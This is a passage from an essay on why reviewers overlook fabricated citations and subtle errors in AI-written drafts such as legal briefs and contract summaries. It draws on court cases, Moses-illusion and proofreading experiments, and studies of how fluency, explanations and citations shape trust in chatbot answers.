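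Fabrications are by far the most common AI error in recorded legal cases. In *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, Burton used Charlotin's data on 342 American cases between June 2023 and October 2025 and found that 91% involved invented cases or citations. Social Science Space also ranks fabrications first, with misrepresented precedents and false quotations lower.

That 91% is the share of cases with at least one fabrication, however, and a single filing often contains other errors as well. These four cases show the mixture:

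| Case | Invented | False quotations | Misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | 13 | 8 | not given |
| *Coomer v. Lindell* | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The *Flycatcher* figures come from NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, and the others from Charlotin. All four count as fabrication cases, but together they contain 25 false quotations and misrepresentations of real authorities as well as 28 invented authorities. Four cases chosen for their detail can't give a reliable ratio, but they show how much the 91% figure leaves out. In *Flowz Digital*, where the lawyer had used Lexis+ AI, misrepresented cases outnumbered invented ones.

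The fabrications may even be why anyone found the other errors. In *Flycatcher*, opposing counsel discovered the false citations and alerted the court. An opponent who finds one nonexistent case has good reason to read the other cited cases closely, but would have less reason to do so if the filing contained nothing worse than a slightly altered quotation.

Some cases involve only subtler errors. Charlotin lists two from 13 November 2025. A Vermont court dealt with a lawyer over a single false quotation, and a New York court publicly censured a lawyer who had misrepresented three cases.

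### Fabrications that got past reviewers

Some fabrications reach print, which suggests that ordinary review doesn't reliably catch them. Haber collects several examples in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*. In May 2025, the White House's Make America Healthy Again Commission published a report with fabricated sources, probably AI-generated, which journalists exposed. The journal *PLOS ONE* retracted an article after finding 18 references that nobody could verify. An investigation by Retraction Watch, which tracks retractions, revealed about a dozen fabricated or erroneous citations in a Springer Nature textbook on machine learning.

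Books for general readers have the same problem. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* was published with several fabricated and misattributed quotations that came from ChatGPT and Claude, according to the OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026).

Government staff, peer reviewers and editors could all have looked up at least some of this material. Checking whether each reference existed would have exposed most of the invented ones, so presumably nobody checked them all. Reviewers may reasonably see their job as judging the argument and assume that the author has read the works cited.

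Even a direct challenge doesn't always lead to a proper check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first of these cases to become widely known, the court and the opposing side questioned the citations. The lawyers responded by submitting copies of the supposed opinions, as Charlotin records, but ChatGPT had written those too. Checking that a cited case exists only works if the reviewer uses a source independent of the model.

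### Why lists of known errors mislead

An error gets into Charlotin's database only if the lawyers miss it before filing, someone finds it afterwards, and a court writes about it. The database omits errors that lawyers caught in time and errors that nobody caught. UNC Law Library finds it "somewhat chilling" that the known cases are only those that were caught and reported by a court. Surveys about errors that reached clients have a similar gap, since people can only report the errors they know about.

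Errors that lawyers catch before filing occasionally come to light by accident. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the brief without reviewing it. The court found seven more quotations that were absent from the rulings or misrepresented. What the clerk found is known only because the lawyer mentioned it while explaining what had gone wrong.

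A made-up example shows how far this can distort the picture. Suppose that a set of drafts contains 100 fabrications and 100 subtle errors. After filing, opponents and judges find 90% of the fabrications that remain but only 10% of the subtle errors. The last column gives the fabrications' share of all the errors that end up on a public list:

| Reviewers catch before filing | Fabrications left | Subtle errors left | Fabrications on the list | Subtle errors on the list | Share |
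|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of fabrications, 20% of subtle errors | 40 | 80 | 36 | 8 | 82% |
| 50% of both | 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 20% of fabrications, 60% of subtle errors | 80 | 40 | 72 | 4 | 95% |

Fabrications make up most of the list in every row, even the one where reviewers are three times as good at catching subtle errors as fabrications. A figure like Burton's 91% is therefore compatible with almost any pattern of detection by reviewers. In the first row, the filings still contain twice as many subtle errors as fabrications, which a reader couldn't tell from the list.

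The 90% and 10% are invented, but fabrications probably are caught far more often than subtle errors. Fabrication is easy to prove, because the case is missing from every database and the lawyer can't produce a copy. A misrepresentation is more open to argument, since lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a case decided. Subtle errors also look like ordinary human mistakes. If a brief gives 5.3% instead of 3.5%, the judge will probably take it for a typing error and not mention AI in the decision, so it won't normally enter Charlotin's database.

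Haber similarly notes that all the known examples of errors spreading from one document to another are ones that somebody detected, so a shortage of examples of lasting, undetected errors is not evidence that such errors are rare.

### What a fair comparison looks like

No published experiment appears to have given human reviewers a document and its source, planted equally plausible fabrications and subtle errors in the document, and counted how many of each the reviewers found. Reviewers who check claims can catch fabrications more easily than subtle errors, because a quick lookup will expose most of them. But there is no good evidence that a plausible fabrication stands out more than a plausible wrong number to reviewers who only read the document.

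Suppose a reader doesn't remember how long the contract is, so clause 47 and the 5.3% cap look equally normal. If the reader only reads the summary, the formula with r at 0.05 and c at 0.95 gives about a 5% chance of catching and fixing either error. If the reader also looks up every clause number in the contract, and this reveals a missing clause 98% of the time, the chance for clause 47 rises to 93%. The chance for the price cap stays at 5%, because only comparing the cap itself with the contract would raise it.

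## Why readers pass over a wrong detail that fits its context

The manager who negotiated the supply contract knows that the price cap is 3.5%, but may still not notice the incorrect 5.3% in the summary. Psychologists have studied such oversights for more than forty years, mostly with trivia questions.

### The Moses illusion

The best-known of these questions is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" The usual reply is "two", even among people who know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first described the effect in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). Psychologists now call it the Moses illusion, and it is the standard example of a semantic illusion.

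According to a psychologist writing in The Conversation, 80% of the participants in the original study missed the error in the Moses question, yet they later named Noah when the researchers asked who took the animals onto the ark. The researchers had also warned them that some questions would be faulty and shown them an example. But the Moses question seems to be an unusually strong case. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time across four such questions.

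Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. Every question offered "can't say" as an option, which was the right choice for the faulty ones. The students still picked the "Moses" answer, the one that would have been right if the question had no error, for 49% of the faulty questions.

Some of them may not have known the facts, but ignorance explains little of the effect. In a later experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach checked what each person knew. Excluding the questions people lacked the knowledge to answer lowered the rate of missed errors only from 54% to 52%, according to *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025).

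### Close substitutes and distant ones

People often fail to notice that a question about how many animals Moses took on the ark should name Noah, but they rarely miss the error if the question names Nixon. The closer the wrong word is in meaning to the right one, the more often they miss it. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis that tabulates twenty years of these experiments, lists a Dutch study by van Oostendorp and de Mul in which participants missed 29% of closely related substitutes and 16% of less related ones.

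Beucler and colleagues tested the same gradient on 200 people with 20 questions. Half of each person's questions were faulty. One group saw close substitutes, such as Moses, and the other saw distant ones, such as Goliath. Separate raters scored each faulty question's similarity to the original from 0 to 100. The close versions averaged 38.7 and the distant ones 23.2.

Each participant answered some questions within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, and others with no time limit. These are the shares of faulty questions that they correctly called unanswerable:

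| Condition | Close substitute | More distant substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Five seconds and a memory task | 13.5% | 28.9% |
| No time limit | 30.1% | 47.2% |

Participants caught fewer than half of the distant substitutes, even with as much time as they wanted. "Distant" is relative here, since Goliath is still a biblical figure.

The surrounding situation also affects whether people notice a wrong detail. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash. In Büttner's table, 26% to 46% noticed the problem for a plane crash, depending on the wording, but 73% to 93% noticed it for a bicycle crash. "Survivors" is equally wrong in both questions, but people expect burials after a plane crash, so the question seems reasonable before they think about who is being buried. When the question referred to the "surviving dead", only 23% noticed.

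This resembles the problem with the termination clause. Readers expect such a clause to mention a breach, a notice and a 30-day period, and the faulty summary mentions all three.

### Where the error gets lost

Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested explanations of where in the process people miss the error. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) reviews those explanations.

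Two findings count against the idea that people notice the error but politely answer the question the experimenter must have meant. If they did, ignoring errors should be harder than reporting them, because it takes an extra step. Reder and Kusbit told participants to ignore errors in one condition and report them in another, and found that ignoring them was faster and led to fewer mistakes. The students in the multiple-choice experiment also had "can't say" as an option on every question.

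People who miss the error don't seem to be skipping the wrong word. Reder and Kusbit showed the questions one word at a time and recorded how long participants spent on each word. Participants spent at least as long on the wrong word when they missed the error as when they caught it.

Another possible explanation is that the right fact doesn't come to mind. To test this, Reder and Kusbit had participants study the relevant facts beforehand. Studying made them faster and more accurate on questions without errors, but they still missed 31% of the errors, compared with 35% without studying.

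That left *partial matching*, the idea that people only roughly compare what they read with what they know, and accept it if enough of it fits. Kamas and colleagues describe memory as a network of linked concepts. Reading the question activates the story of the Ark and the reader's associations with Moses. Moses and Noah are both bearded old men from the Bible with a story about water, so the name adds to the impression of a match. Nixon has no such links, so readers notice the mismatch.

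A related account, the "good-enough" view of language, puts more weight on effort. On this view, people often work out only as much of the meaning as the task seems to need. Both accounts treat rough matching as the normal way to read. But a good reason to be careful should help a lot if people read roughly because it usually suffices, and less if the matching itself is coarse.

Kamas and colleagues tried several ways of making people more careful. They also counted how often participants rejected sound questions, to see whether participants had become better at detecting errors or just more willing to call questions faulty. In one experiment, some participants only looked for errors and didn't have to answer the questions. They took longer and were more willing to call a question faulty, but they were not reliably better at telling faulty questions from sound ones.

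Putting the critical word in capitals, as in "How many animals of each kind did MOSES take on the ark?", worked a little better. Across two experiments, the share of errors that participants missed fell from 34% to 25%. They got slightly better at telling flawed questions from sound ones, but they also became more willing to reject anything in capitals. In the first experiment, false alarms rose from 4% to 9%.

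An indirect hint produced the cleanest improvement. Just before the Ark question, some participants answered a question about something that distinguishes Moses from Noah, such as which sea Moses parted. They missed 30% of the errors, compared with 41% or 42% after other questions, and their general willingness to call a question wrong didn't change reliably. Kamas and colleagues conclude that people match individual features of a word, so drawing attention to the whole word highlights the features that fit as well as those that don't.

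Other experiments suggest that effort does matter. Büttner lists a Dutch study by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997), in which participants told to put accuracy first missed 18.3% of the errors, compared with 32.9% for those told to balance accuracy and speed. Without the false-alarm rates, it is hard to know how much of this difference came from participants simply being more willing to report an error. *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* reports that a hard-to-read typeface also helped people catch faulty questions but made them worse at answering sound ones.

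Motivation alone seems to do little. When Speckmann and Unkelbach let participants win money for correct answers and lose it for wrong ones, the illusion shrank only slightly. Removing the time limit helped more in the experiment by Beucler and colleagues, where it more than doubled the detection rate for close substitutes. But participants still missed about 70% of them, even though they knew that some of the questions were impossible to answer.

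A reader can still catch an error after the coarse first match, but "read it carefully" is a weak instruction. The experiment with Moses and the sea suggests that a reviewer would do better with a specific question in mind. For the termination clause, the question might be "What has to happen during the 30 days?"

People who miss an error may still feel some doubt about their answer. Under time pressure, participants who missed a close substitute for the right word were about 74% confident in their answer, compared with 89% when they correctly answered a question with no error. Beucler and colleagues think this suggests that the right word is also partly active in memory. However, someone who feels 74% sure has little reason to look the answer up.

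### What expertise changes

Years of working with the facts might help readers catch errors more than a few minutes of studying them does. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked graduate students in biology and history to look for errors while answering questions from both fields. One question was about which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil in, when they were searching for gold. Another, quoted in The Conversation, was about how many atoms of oxygen water has, and included the false statement that water contains two atoms of helium.

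The students were better at catching errors in their own field, but they still missed some, even when the researchers bolded and underlined the errors. A biologist surely knows that water contains hydrogen and is unlikely to have skipped an underlined word. Cantor and Marsh suggest that even experts sometimes judge whether a statement seems true without recalling the fact.

The manager who negotiated the price cap is therefore still the best person to read the summary, but may miss a wrong figure despite knowing the right one. The comparison with graduate students is loose, because someone who argued for weeks over 3.5% may remember it more vividly than a historian remembers the gold rush, or less clearly after negotiating six other contracts.

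Missing an error can also make it harder to catch later. Kamas and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment in which they asked participants for the right name after they had answered the questions. Those who had seen a faulty question gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for those who had seen the correct version. Similarly, a manager who reads past "5.3%" might come to remember it as the agreed figure, so it will look right in the next draft.

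Similar work with short stories found that people picked up false information even when it contradicted what they had known two weeks earlier. According to The Conversation, slowing down a recording of the stories or printing the false details in red made people more likely to pick up the errors. Asking readers to judge each sentence helped, but they caught only about 30% of the errors, though they should have known enough to catch at least 70%.

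### Proofreading by type of error

Trivia questions are a long way from ordinary review. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, used something closer to it: passages of about 350 words on subjects such as mountaineering and speech. Each passage contained eight errors of spelling, eight of grammar and eight of meaning. The readers were 24 people aged 18 to 24 and 24 aged 64 to 79, and they had seven minutes for each passage. The table shows how many errors they found and corrected:

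| Type of error | Example | Found and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "broght" for "brought" | 76% |
| Grammar | "it plaster itself on the mountain" | 63% |
| Meaning | "moon" for "sun" | 39% |

A reader can see that "broght" is misspelled without looking at any other word. To catch the wrong verb form, they have to connect the verb with its subject. To catch an error of meaning, such as the reference to the moon, they have to follow what the passage is about. The older readers caught spelling errors as well as the younger ones did, but were worse at catching errors of grammar and meaning.

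Language models seldom misspell words, so the errors in an AI draft are mostly errors of meaning, which proofreaders find hardest to catch. Most subtle errors are probably even harder to catch than the ones Shafto tested. Shafto chose meaning errors that clashed with the passage, for example by swapping "smokers" and "nonsmokers", whereas nothing in the contract summary clashes with 5.3%. Shafto's passages also had an error about every 15 words, and people detect a larger share of errors when errors are common.

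In other passages, Shafto printed the errors in bold italics so that readers only had to correct them. They corrected 83%, compared with 59% when they had to find the errors themselves. Finding the errors was thus the main difficulty, but readers still left about one in six marked errors uncorrected. In the formula for catching a single error, these failures lower *c*, the chance that someone corrects the text.

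### Missing, repeated and swapped words

Readers also miss errors that make a sentence ungrammatical, if the words involved are small enough. *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reviews experiments in which people read single sentences and, after some of them, said whether anything was wrong. Readers noticed about 90% of repeated nouns ("the swing swing") and 86% of swapped adjacent words ("the boy on sat the school bus"), but only 67% of the cases where "the" was missing and 46% of those where it appeared twice.

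The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. When readers missed a repeated "the", their eyes moved just as they did over a correct sentence. Looking directly at both copies raised the detection rate only to 66%. Reading slowly doesn't help much either. Slower adult readers did slightly better, but children of seven and eight, who read very slowly and looked at nearly every word, did no better than chance on a repeated "the".

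Huang and Staub favour an explanation in which the reader works out, very quickly and without being aware of it, what the writer probably meant. In symbols,

**P(intended | seen) is proportional to P(intended) × P(seen | intended)**

The first factor on the right is how likely the writer was to mean a given sentence. The second is how likely a slip by the writer or the reader was to make that sentence look like the one on the page. People often drop or repeat "the", so the reader mentally corrects the sentence and keeps reading.

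Reading a wrong phrase as what the writer probably meant is helpful in everyday reading, but in a contract it could hide a serious mistake. Suppose a summary allows termination "if a material breach is remedied within 30 days", with "not" missing. A reader might expect 999 out of 1,000 such clauses to say "not remedied", and might expect a writer to leave out the "not", or a reader to overlook it, one time in 200. The odds that the writer meant "not remedied" are then 999 × 0.005 to 1, or about 5 to 1. The reader understands the clause as the parties intended and doesn't notice that the written words mean the opposite.

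Those numbers are invented, and readers probably notice a missing "not" more often than a missing "the", because "not" carries more meaning. But a reviewer who can explain a clause correctly hasn't necessarily read what is on the page.

### Wrong numbers

This kind of inference doesn't help a reader with the price cap. A reader with no reason to expect 3.5% rather than 5.3% sees no error to correct and takes 5.3% to be the cap.

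The figure doesn't look wrong either. Scrambling a word usually produces a non-word, but nearly any digits with a decimal point between them make a valid percentage. "5.3%" has the right form, suits the sentence and is a believable limit on price rises. A reader can reject it only by comparing it with another value in the text or in memory.

People often remember numbers only roughly. According to fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, people store both an exact figure and its general meaning, and the exact figure fades sooner. After a week, the manager may remember only that the cap was "a few per cent", which fits 5.3% as well as 3.5%.

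Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time Required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, found that people take longer to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are close, such as 5 and 6, than when they are far apart, such as 2 and 9. Closeness in size seems to play the same role here as closeness in meaning does with Moses and Nixon.

If so, a rough memory protects the buyer against the most expensive mistakes. A cap of 35% would allow a rise of 350,000 on a contract worth 1 million a year, but almost anyone who remembered "a few per cent" would notice it. The change to 5.3% costs 18,000 and fits that memory. A small change can still stand out if it crosses a limit the reader cares about. A buyer whose company never accepts caps above 5% has a reason to question 5.3%, but not 4.9%, even though both are wrong.

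There is much less direct evidence on wrong figures in prose than on wrong names. None of Beucler and colleagues' 20 questions changes a figure, and Moyer and Landauer timed people comparing digits, which is a different task from reading a report. Nahar and colleagues' experiment comes closer because it included an altered height for Napoleon, but the model had added a false remark about his being short. The claim that readers miss close numbers more than distant ones is a reasonable extension of these results, but they don't provide a detection rate for a wrong percentage.

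### Altered clauses

*Recognition memory for syntactic and semantic aspects of connected discourse* (Sachs, 1967) reports a classic test of memory for sentences. People listened to short passages, then heard a sentence and had to say whether it was identical to one in the passage or slightly changed. In one passage, a lens maker sent a letter to Galileo. One changed version altered the meaning, so that Galileo sent the letter to the lens maker. Others kept the meaning and changed only the word order or made the sentence passive.

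Listeners noticed all these changes when tested immediately. After another 80 syllables, or about half a minute of speech, they still remembered the gist, so they noticed most changes of meaning, but they were close to guessing on changes of form.

This seems reassuring for contracts, where meaning is what counts. But a legal change of meaning can leave the gist almost untouched. For someone who has recently read the contract and now reads a summary, Sachs's result suggests something like this:

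| Change | What happens to the gist | Likely to be noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's right to terminate becomes the supplier's | The roles are reversed | Yes |
| "The supplier shall replace faulty goods" becomes "Faulty goods shall be replaced by the supplier" | Nothing | No, but it is harmless |
| "Material breach" becomes "breach" | Still a right to leave after a breach | Probably not |
| The 30 days for fixing a breach become 30 days for terminating | Still breach, notice, 30 days, termination | Probably not |

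The results in the table are predictions, and a contract lawyer would do better on the last two rows than predicted. For a lawyer, "a period to put things right" may well be part of the gist of a termination clause. Most purchasing managers would remember less of the clause.

Sachs's listeners were good at noticing changes of meaning, while Shafto's proofreaders missed most of the meaning errors, probably because the listeners had just heard the original. The proofreaders had never seen one and had to find errors from the passage alone. A reviewer who reads only the AI summary also has no original to compare it with.

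Reading the whole contract before the summary helps a reviewer, but less than it may seem. Eighty syllables is about 50 or 60 words, shorter than many single clauses, so by the time the reviewer reaches the summary, they are comparing it with their own gist of the contract. To notice that the condition about remedy is missing, they need to put the two clauses side by side and check what each phrase applies to.

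### Wrong dates

Models rarely produce impossible dates like 31 April. A contract, for example, might start on either 1 April or 1 July. Adding the day of the week often exposes a wrong date, but it wouldn't expose a swap between these two, because they are 13 weeks apart and always fall on the same weekday.

Experiments on semantic illusions have rarely used dates. One of the 20 questions from Beucler and colleagues moves the New Year festival from 31 December to 31 January, but most people would be much more likely to notice that than a wrong start date in a contract, because they already know when New Year is. A contract's start date is arbitrary, and someone who wasn't involved in the negotiations has no expectation of what it should be.

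A reader could still catch the wrong date by noticing that it conflicts with another one. If the summary also said that the supplier would make the first delivery on 1 April, deliveries would begin three months before the contract did. But the two dates may be pages apart, and each looks fine by itself. Shafto cites earlier work by Zabrucky and colleagues in which older adults spotted surface errors as well as younger ones did, but were worse at spotting contradictions within a text, especially between passages that weren't next to each other.

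Some conflicts also take arithmetic to notice. Suppose the summary describes a one-year contract that starts on 1 July and ends on 31 March. Nothing looks odd until the reader counts the months and gets nine.

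## How fluent prose and tidy formatting lower suspicion

The contract summary is easy to read because its sentences are clear and its spelling is perfect. Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency*, and people tend to take it as a sign of truth.

In *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (2008), Song and Schwarz explain how easy reading could lead to less checking. Familiar material is usually easy to read, so people who find a text easy assume they have seen its content before, even if it is easy to read only because the type is clear. They then infer that other people probably believe it too, which makes it seem true and gives them little reason to examine it.

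The most direct evidence is that people more readily believe what is easy to process. Song and Schwarz cite an experiment in which people were more likely to accept statements such as "Orsono is a city in Chile" when the colour of the type stood out clearly from the background. In another, people found the saying "woes unite foes" more believable than a non-rhyming version with the same meaning. The evidence that belief then reduces checking is less direct and comes from studies of persuasive messages and stereotypes.

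A well-written summary should make its right and wrong details equally believable, because "5.3%" is no easier to read than "3.5%". Fluency therefore doesn't explain why a reviewer misses one particular detail. If the theory is correct, fluency mainly raises the reviewer's response criterion, which is the amount of evidence they need before querying anything in the text.

### Hard-to-read type

Song and Schwarz tested the theory with the Moses question. They first asked 32 students a sound question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, then the faulty one about Moses. Some students saw both questions in black Arial and the others saw them in grey Brush Script, which is harder to read. In a second experiment, they asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua in the Bible story, which is really about Jonah.

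Kwon (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, repeated the first experiment online with 52 people, having registered the main analysis in advance. The table shows how many people answered the faulty question as if nothing were wrong, and how many answered "Switzerland" to the sound one:

| Experiment | Missed the error: easy type | Missed the error: hard type | "Switzerland": easy type | "Switzerland": hard type |
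|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, 2008 | 88% | 53% | 88% | 53% |
| Joshua, 2008 | 47% | 23% | 63% | 50% |
| Moses, 2024 | 92% | 69% | 50% | 58% |

In the first experiment, the hard-to-read type reduced wrong answers to the faulty question and right answers to the sound one by exactly the same amount. Nobody called the sound question faulty, but more students named another country or said they didn't know. The type seems to have made them doubt the first answer that came to mind, right or wrong. In the second experiment, right answers to the sound question fell by less, and that drop could have been chance.

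The replication found the same effect on the Moses question but none on the sound one. The evidence is thin, however. The p-value was 0.04, and one different answer could have pushed it above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only one person in the easy condition and three in the hard one gave the correct answer, "can't say". When Kwon also counted replies such as "Moses didn't build the ark", the totals were one and seven.

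The broader idea that hard-to-read type makes people think more carefully has held up less well. In the best-known experiment supporting it, people solved more trick maths problems when the type was hard to read. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on how many problems people solved, either overall or under any of the conditions examined, including different levels of cognitive ability and different settings.

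Korn, Ries and colleagues tested whether hard-to-read type reduces framing effects, in which different wordings of the same options lead people to choose differently. They found no reliable effect in studies of 158 and 271 people, but some reduction in a preregistered study of 732.

Hard-to-read type may help people notice a wrong name, but the evidence comes from three small experiments with two faulty questions in total. Reviewers have no good reason to print their drafts in a hard-to-read font such as Brush Script. Song and Schwarz expect the effect to disappear when readers attribute the difficulty to the font, as a reviewer who had chosen it would. The experiments also kept the wording the same, so they didn't test the effect of smoother prose.

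### A typing error in the same sentence

In three studies, Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, tested whether a small difficulty in reading, such as a typo or a missing word, makes people more careful and helps them notice a wrong name nearby. They found signs of the opposite, as the second error seemed to distract people from the error of meaning. They found no clear evidence that noticing a typo made people process the sentence more deeply, and suggest that shallow reading may be the default.

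Perhaps a reader who has found one fault feels done with the sentence. Whatever the reason, the result counts against the idea that wrong details in AI drafts go unnoticed because there are no typos to make the reader concentrate. But a typo can also help more slowly, if the reviewer takes it as a sign of careless work and checks the whole passage against its source.

### Typos as a warning sign

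Readers think less of a text that contains surface errors. *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness* reports a randomised experiment in which spelling errors made online health information seem less trustworthy to laypeople. NewsLab describes four experiments by Alyssa Appelman and Mike Schmierbach in which grammatical errors could lower the perceived quality and credibility of a news story, depending on how many there were.

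Whether this suspicion is useful depends on how often surface errors and wrong details occur together. Suppose a person writes a report of 1,000 passages, 100 of which contain a wrong detail. The writer was tired or rushed during some of the work, so 30% of the wrong passages also contain a typo, compared with 10% of the correct ones. An AI model writes another report with just as many wrong details, but leaves a typo in only 1% of passages, whether they are right or wrong. (All these numbers are invented.)

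| Writer | Passages with a typo | Wrong among them | Passages without a typo | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 120 | 30 (25%) | 880 | 70 (8%) |
| AI model | 10 | 1 (10%) | 990 | 99 (10%) |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

**odds that a passage with a typo is wrong = odds that any passage is wrong × (share of wrong passages with a typo ÷ share of correct passages with a typo)**

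For the person's report, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio in brackets is 3, so a typo raises the odds to 1 to 3, a 25% chance. For the AI report, the ratio is 1 because typos are equally common in right and wrong passages, so a typo leaves the odds unchanged. Typos would be just as useless a cue if they were more frequent, since the ratio would still be 1 if the model made them in 20% of right passages and 20% of wrong ones.

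Now suppose the reviewer has time to compare 120 passages with their sources. In the person's report, choosing the passages with typos would lead the reviewer to 30 of the wrong details. In the AI report, choosing by typos would lead to 12 on average, the same as choosing at random.

A long stretch of clean text can also mislead a reviewer about the writer. Suppose half of writers are careful and leave a typo in 2% of their passages, while the other half are careless and leave one in 10%. After 50 clean passages, the odds are about 70 to 1 that the writer is careful. But if both kinds of writer use an AI model that removes every typo from their drafts, the odds remain even. A reviewer used to human drafts may still feel that the writer must have been careful.

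### Do surface errors go with errors of content?

The argument assumes that surface and content errors go together in human writing. That is plausible, but no study appears to have counted both in the same drafts. The closest evidence comes from *Spelling errors in health and medical abstracts*, which searched more than 21 million abstracts from 2008 to 2024 for over 4,000 common misspellings. Abstracts with two spelling errors had about 8% fewer citations than those with none.

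Citations show how much attention a paper received, though, not whether its figures were right. Median Watch's *Casual inference and pubic health*, an earlier post on the same subject, also warns that a spelling error doesn't undermine a paper's content. And typos have always been too rare in published abstracts to identify many bad ones. The search found 48,420 errors, about one for every 430 abstracts, and the rate has been falling since 2016. The researchers suggest that language models may explain the recent reduction, but the fall began six years before ChatGPT came out.

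There is better evidence that AI has changed what readers can infer from style. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before formal publication. They identified probable AI assistance from the wording of the abstracts and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a journal or at a conference among papers written without AI, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers.

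The same reversal appeared in the scores that expert reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Kusumegi and colleagues argue that sophisticated prose was once a useful, if imperfect, sign of a careful team because it took effort to write, and that it loses this value when a model can produce it with almost no effort.

This effect differs from processing fluency, because long words and sentences make a text harder to read. The study also measured publication rather than accuracy, and its detector would miss authors who heavily edited the AI's text. The reversal doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers are worse overall. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analysed 69,209 health informatics articles and concluded that AI assistance isn't simply a marker of lower quality.

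*In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Nicole Ellison, an expert in online communication, who thinks a typo may now suggest that the writer cared enough to write the text personally. A typo would then be a clue to who wrote a passage, but it wouldn't help a reviewer much in deciding whether the price cap is right.

### Length and confident wording

Experiments with AI answers show more directly what makes people trust a text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), people read an AI's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the main experiment on style, 179 participants saw explanations of three lengths, in which the model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

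Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. The typical long explanation was 64 to 115 words long, depending on the model, so even one extra paragraph can make an answer more convincing without making its errors easier to see.

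Confident wording also had a strong effect. People trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. Trusting confident wording more would be sensible if it reflected how likely the answer was to be right. Steyvers and colleagues compared the wording with the probability the model gave its answer. Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. People's scores improved when the researchers selected cases in which the wording matched the model's probability.

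A contract summary rarely contains wording that expresses uncertainty. A model may give "5.3%" only a slightly higher probability than "3.5%" and still state it as flatly as a detail it was very unlikely to get wrong.

The experiments used older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), and most participants knew little about the subjects. A contract lawyer judging an answer about contracts would probably rely less on its tone than they did.

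### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. These are the results for the wrong answers:

| What came with the wrong answer | Share who agreed with it | Confidence in own final answer (1 to 7) |
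|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Agreement was high throughout because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Sources made them less likely to accept it, but also more confident in their final answers.

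The sources were real and mostly accurate, so opening one could expose the error, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source still usually got the answer wrong, but they were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources and didn't open them. People who open sources may also be more careful in other ways, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference.

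Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put the share at about half. People still agreed with the self-contradicting answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, so the lower agreement may partly reflect other differences between the questions.

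Citations can also reassure people who don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Even random citations raised trust, but people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, a much larger experiment with 4,927 Americans, Li and Aral (2025) found that reference links raised trust in AI search results just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid.

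These two studies measured trust, while Kim and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong answers, so the two sets of results can both be right. A citation makes an error more believable to someone who doesn't read the source, but easier to catch for someone who does. In a contract summary, "5.3% (clause 12)" would look better supported than "5.3%", but the reviewer would also know which clause to check.

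### Researchers judging chatbot answers

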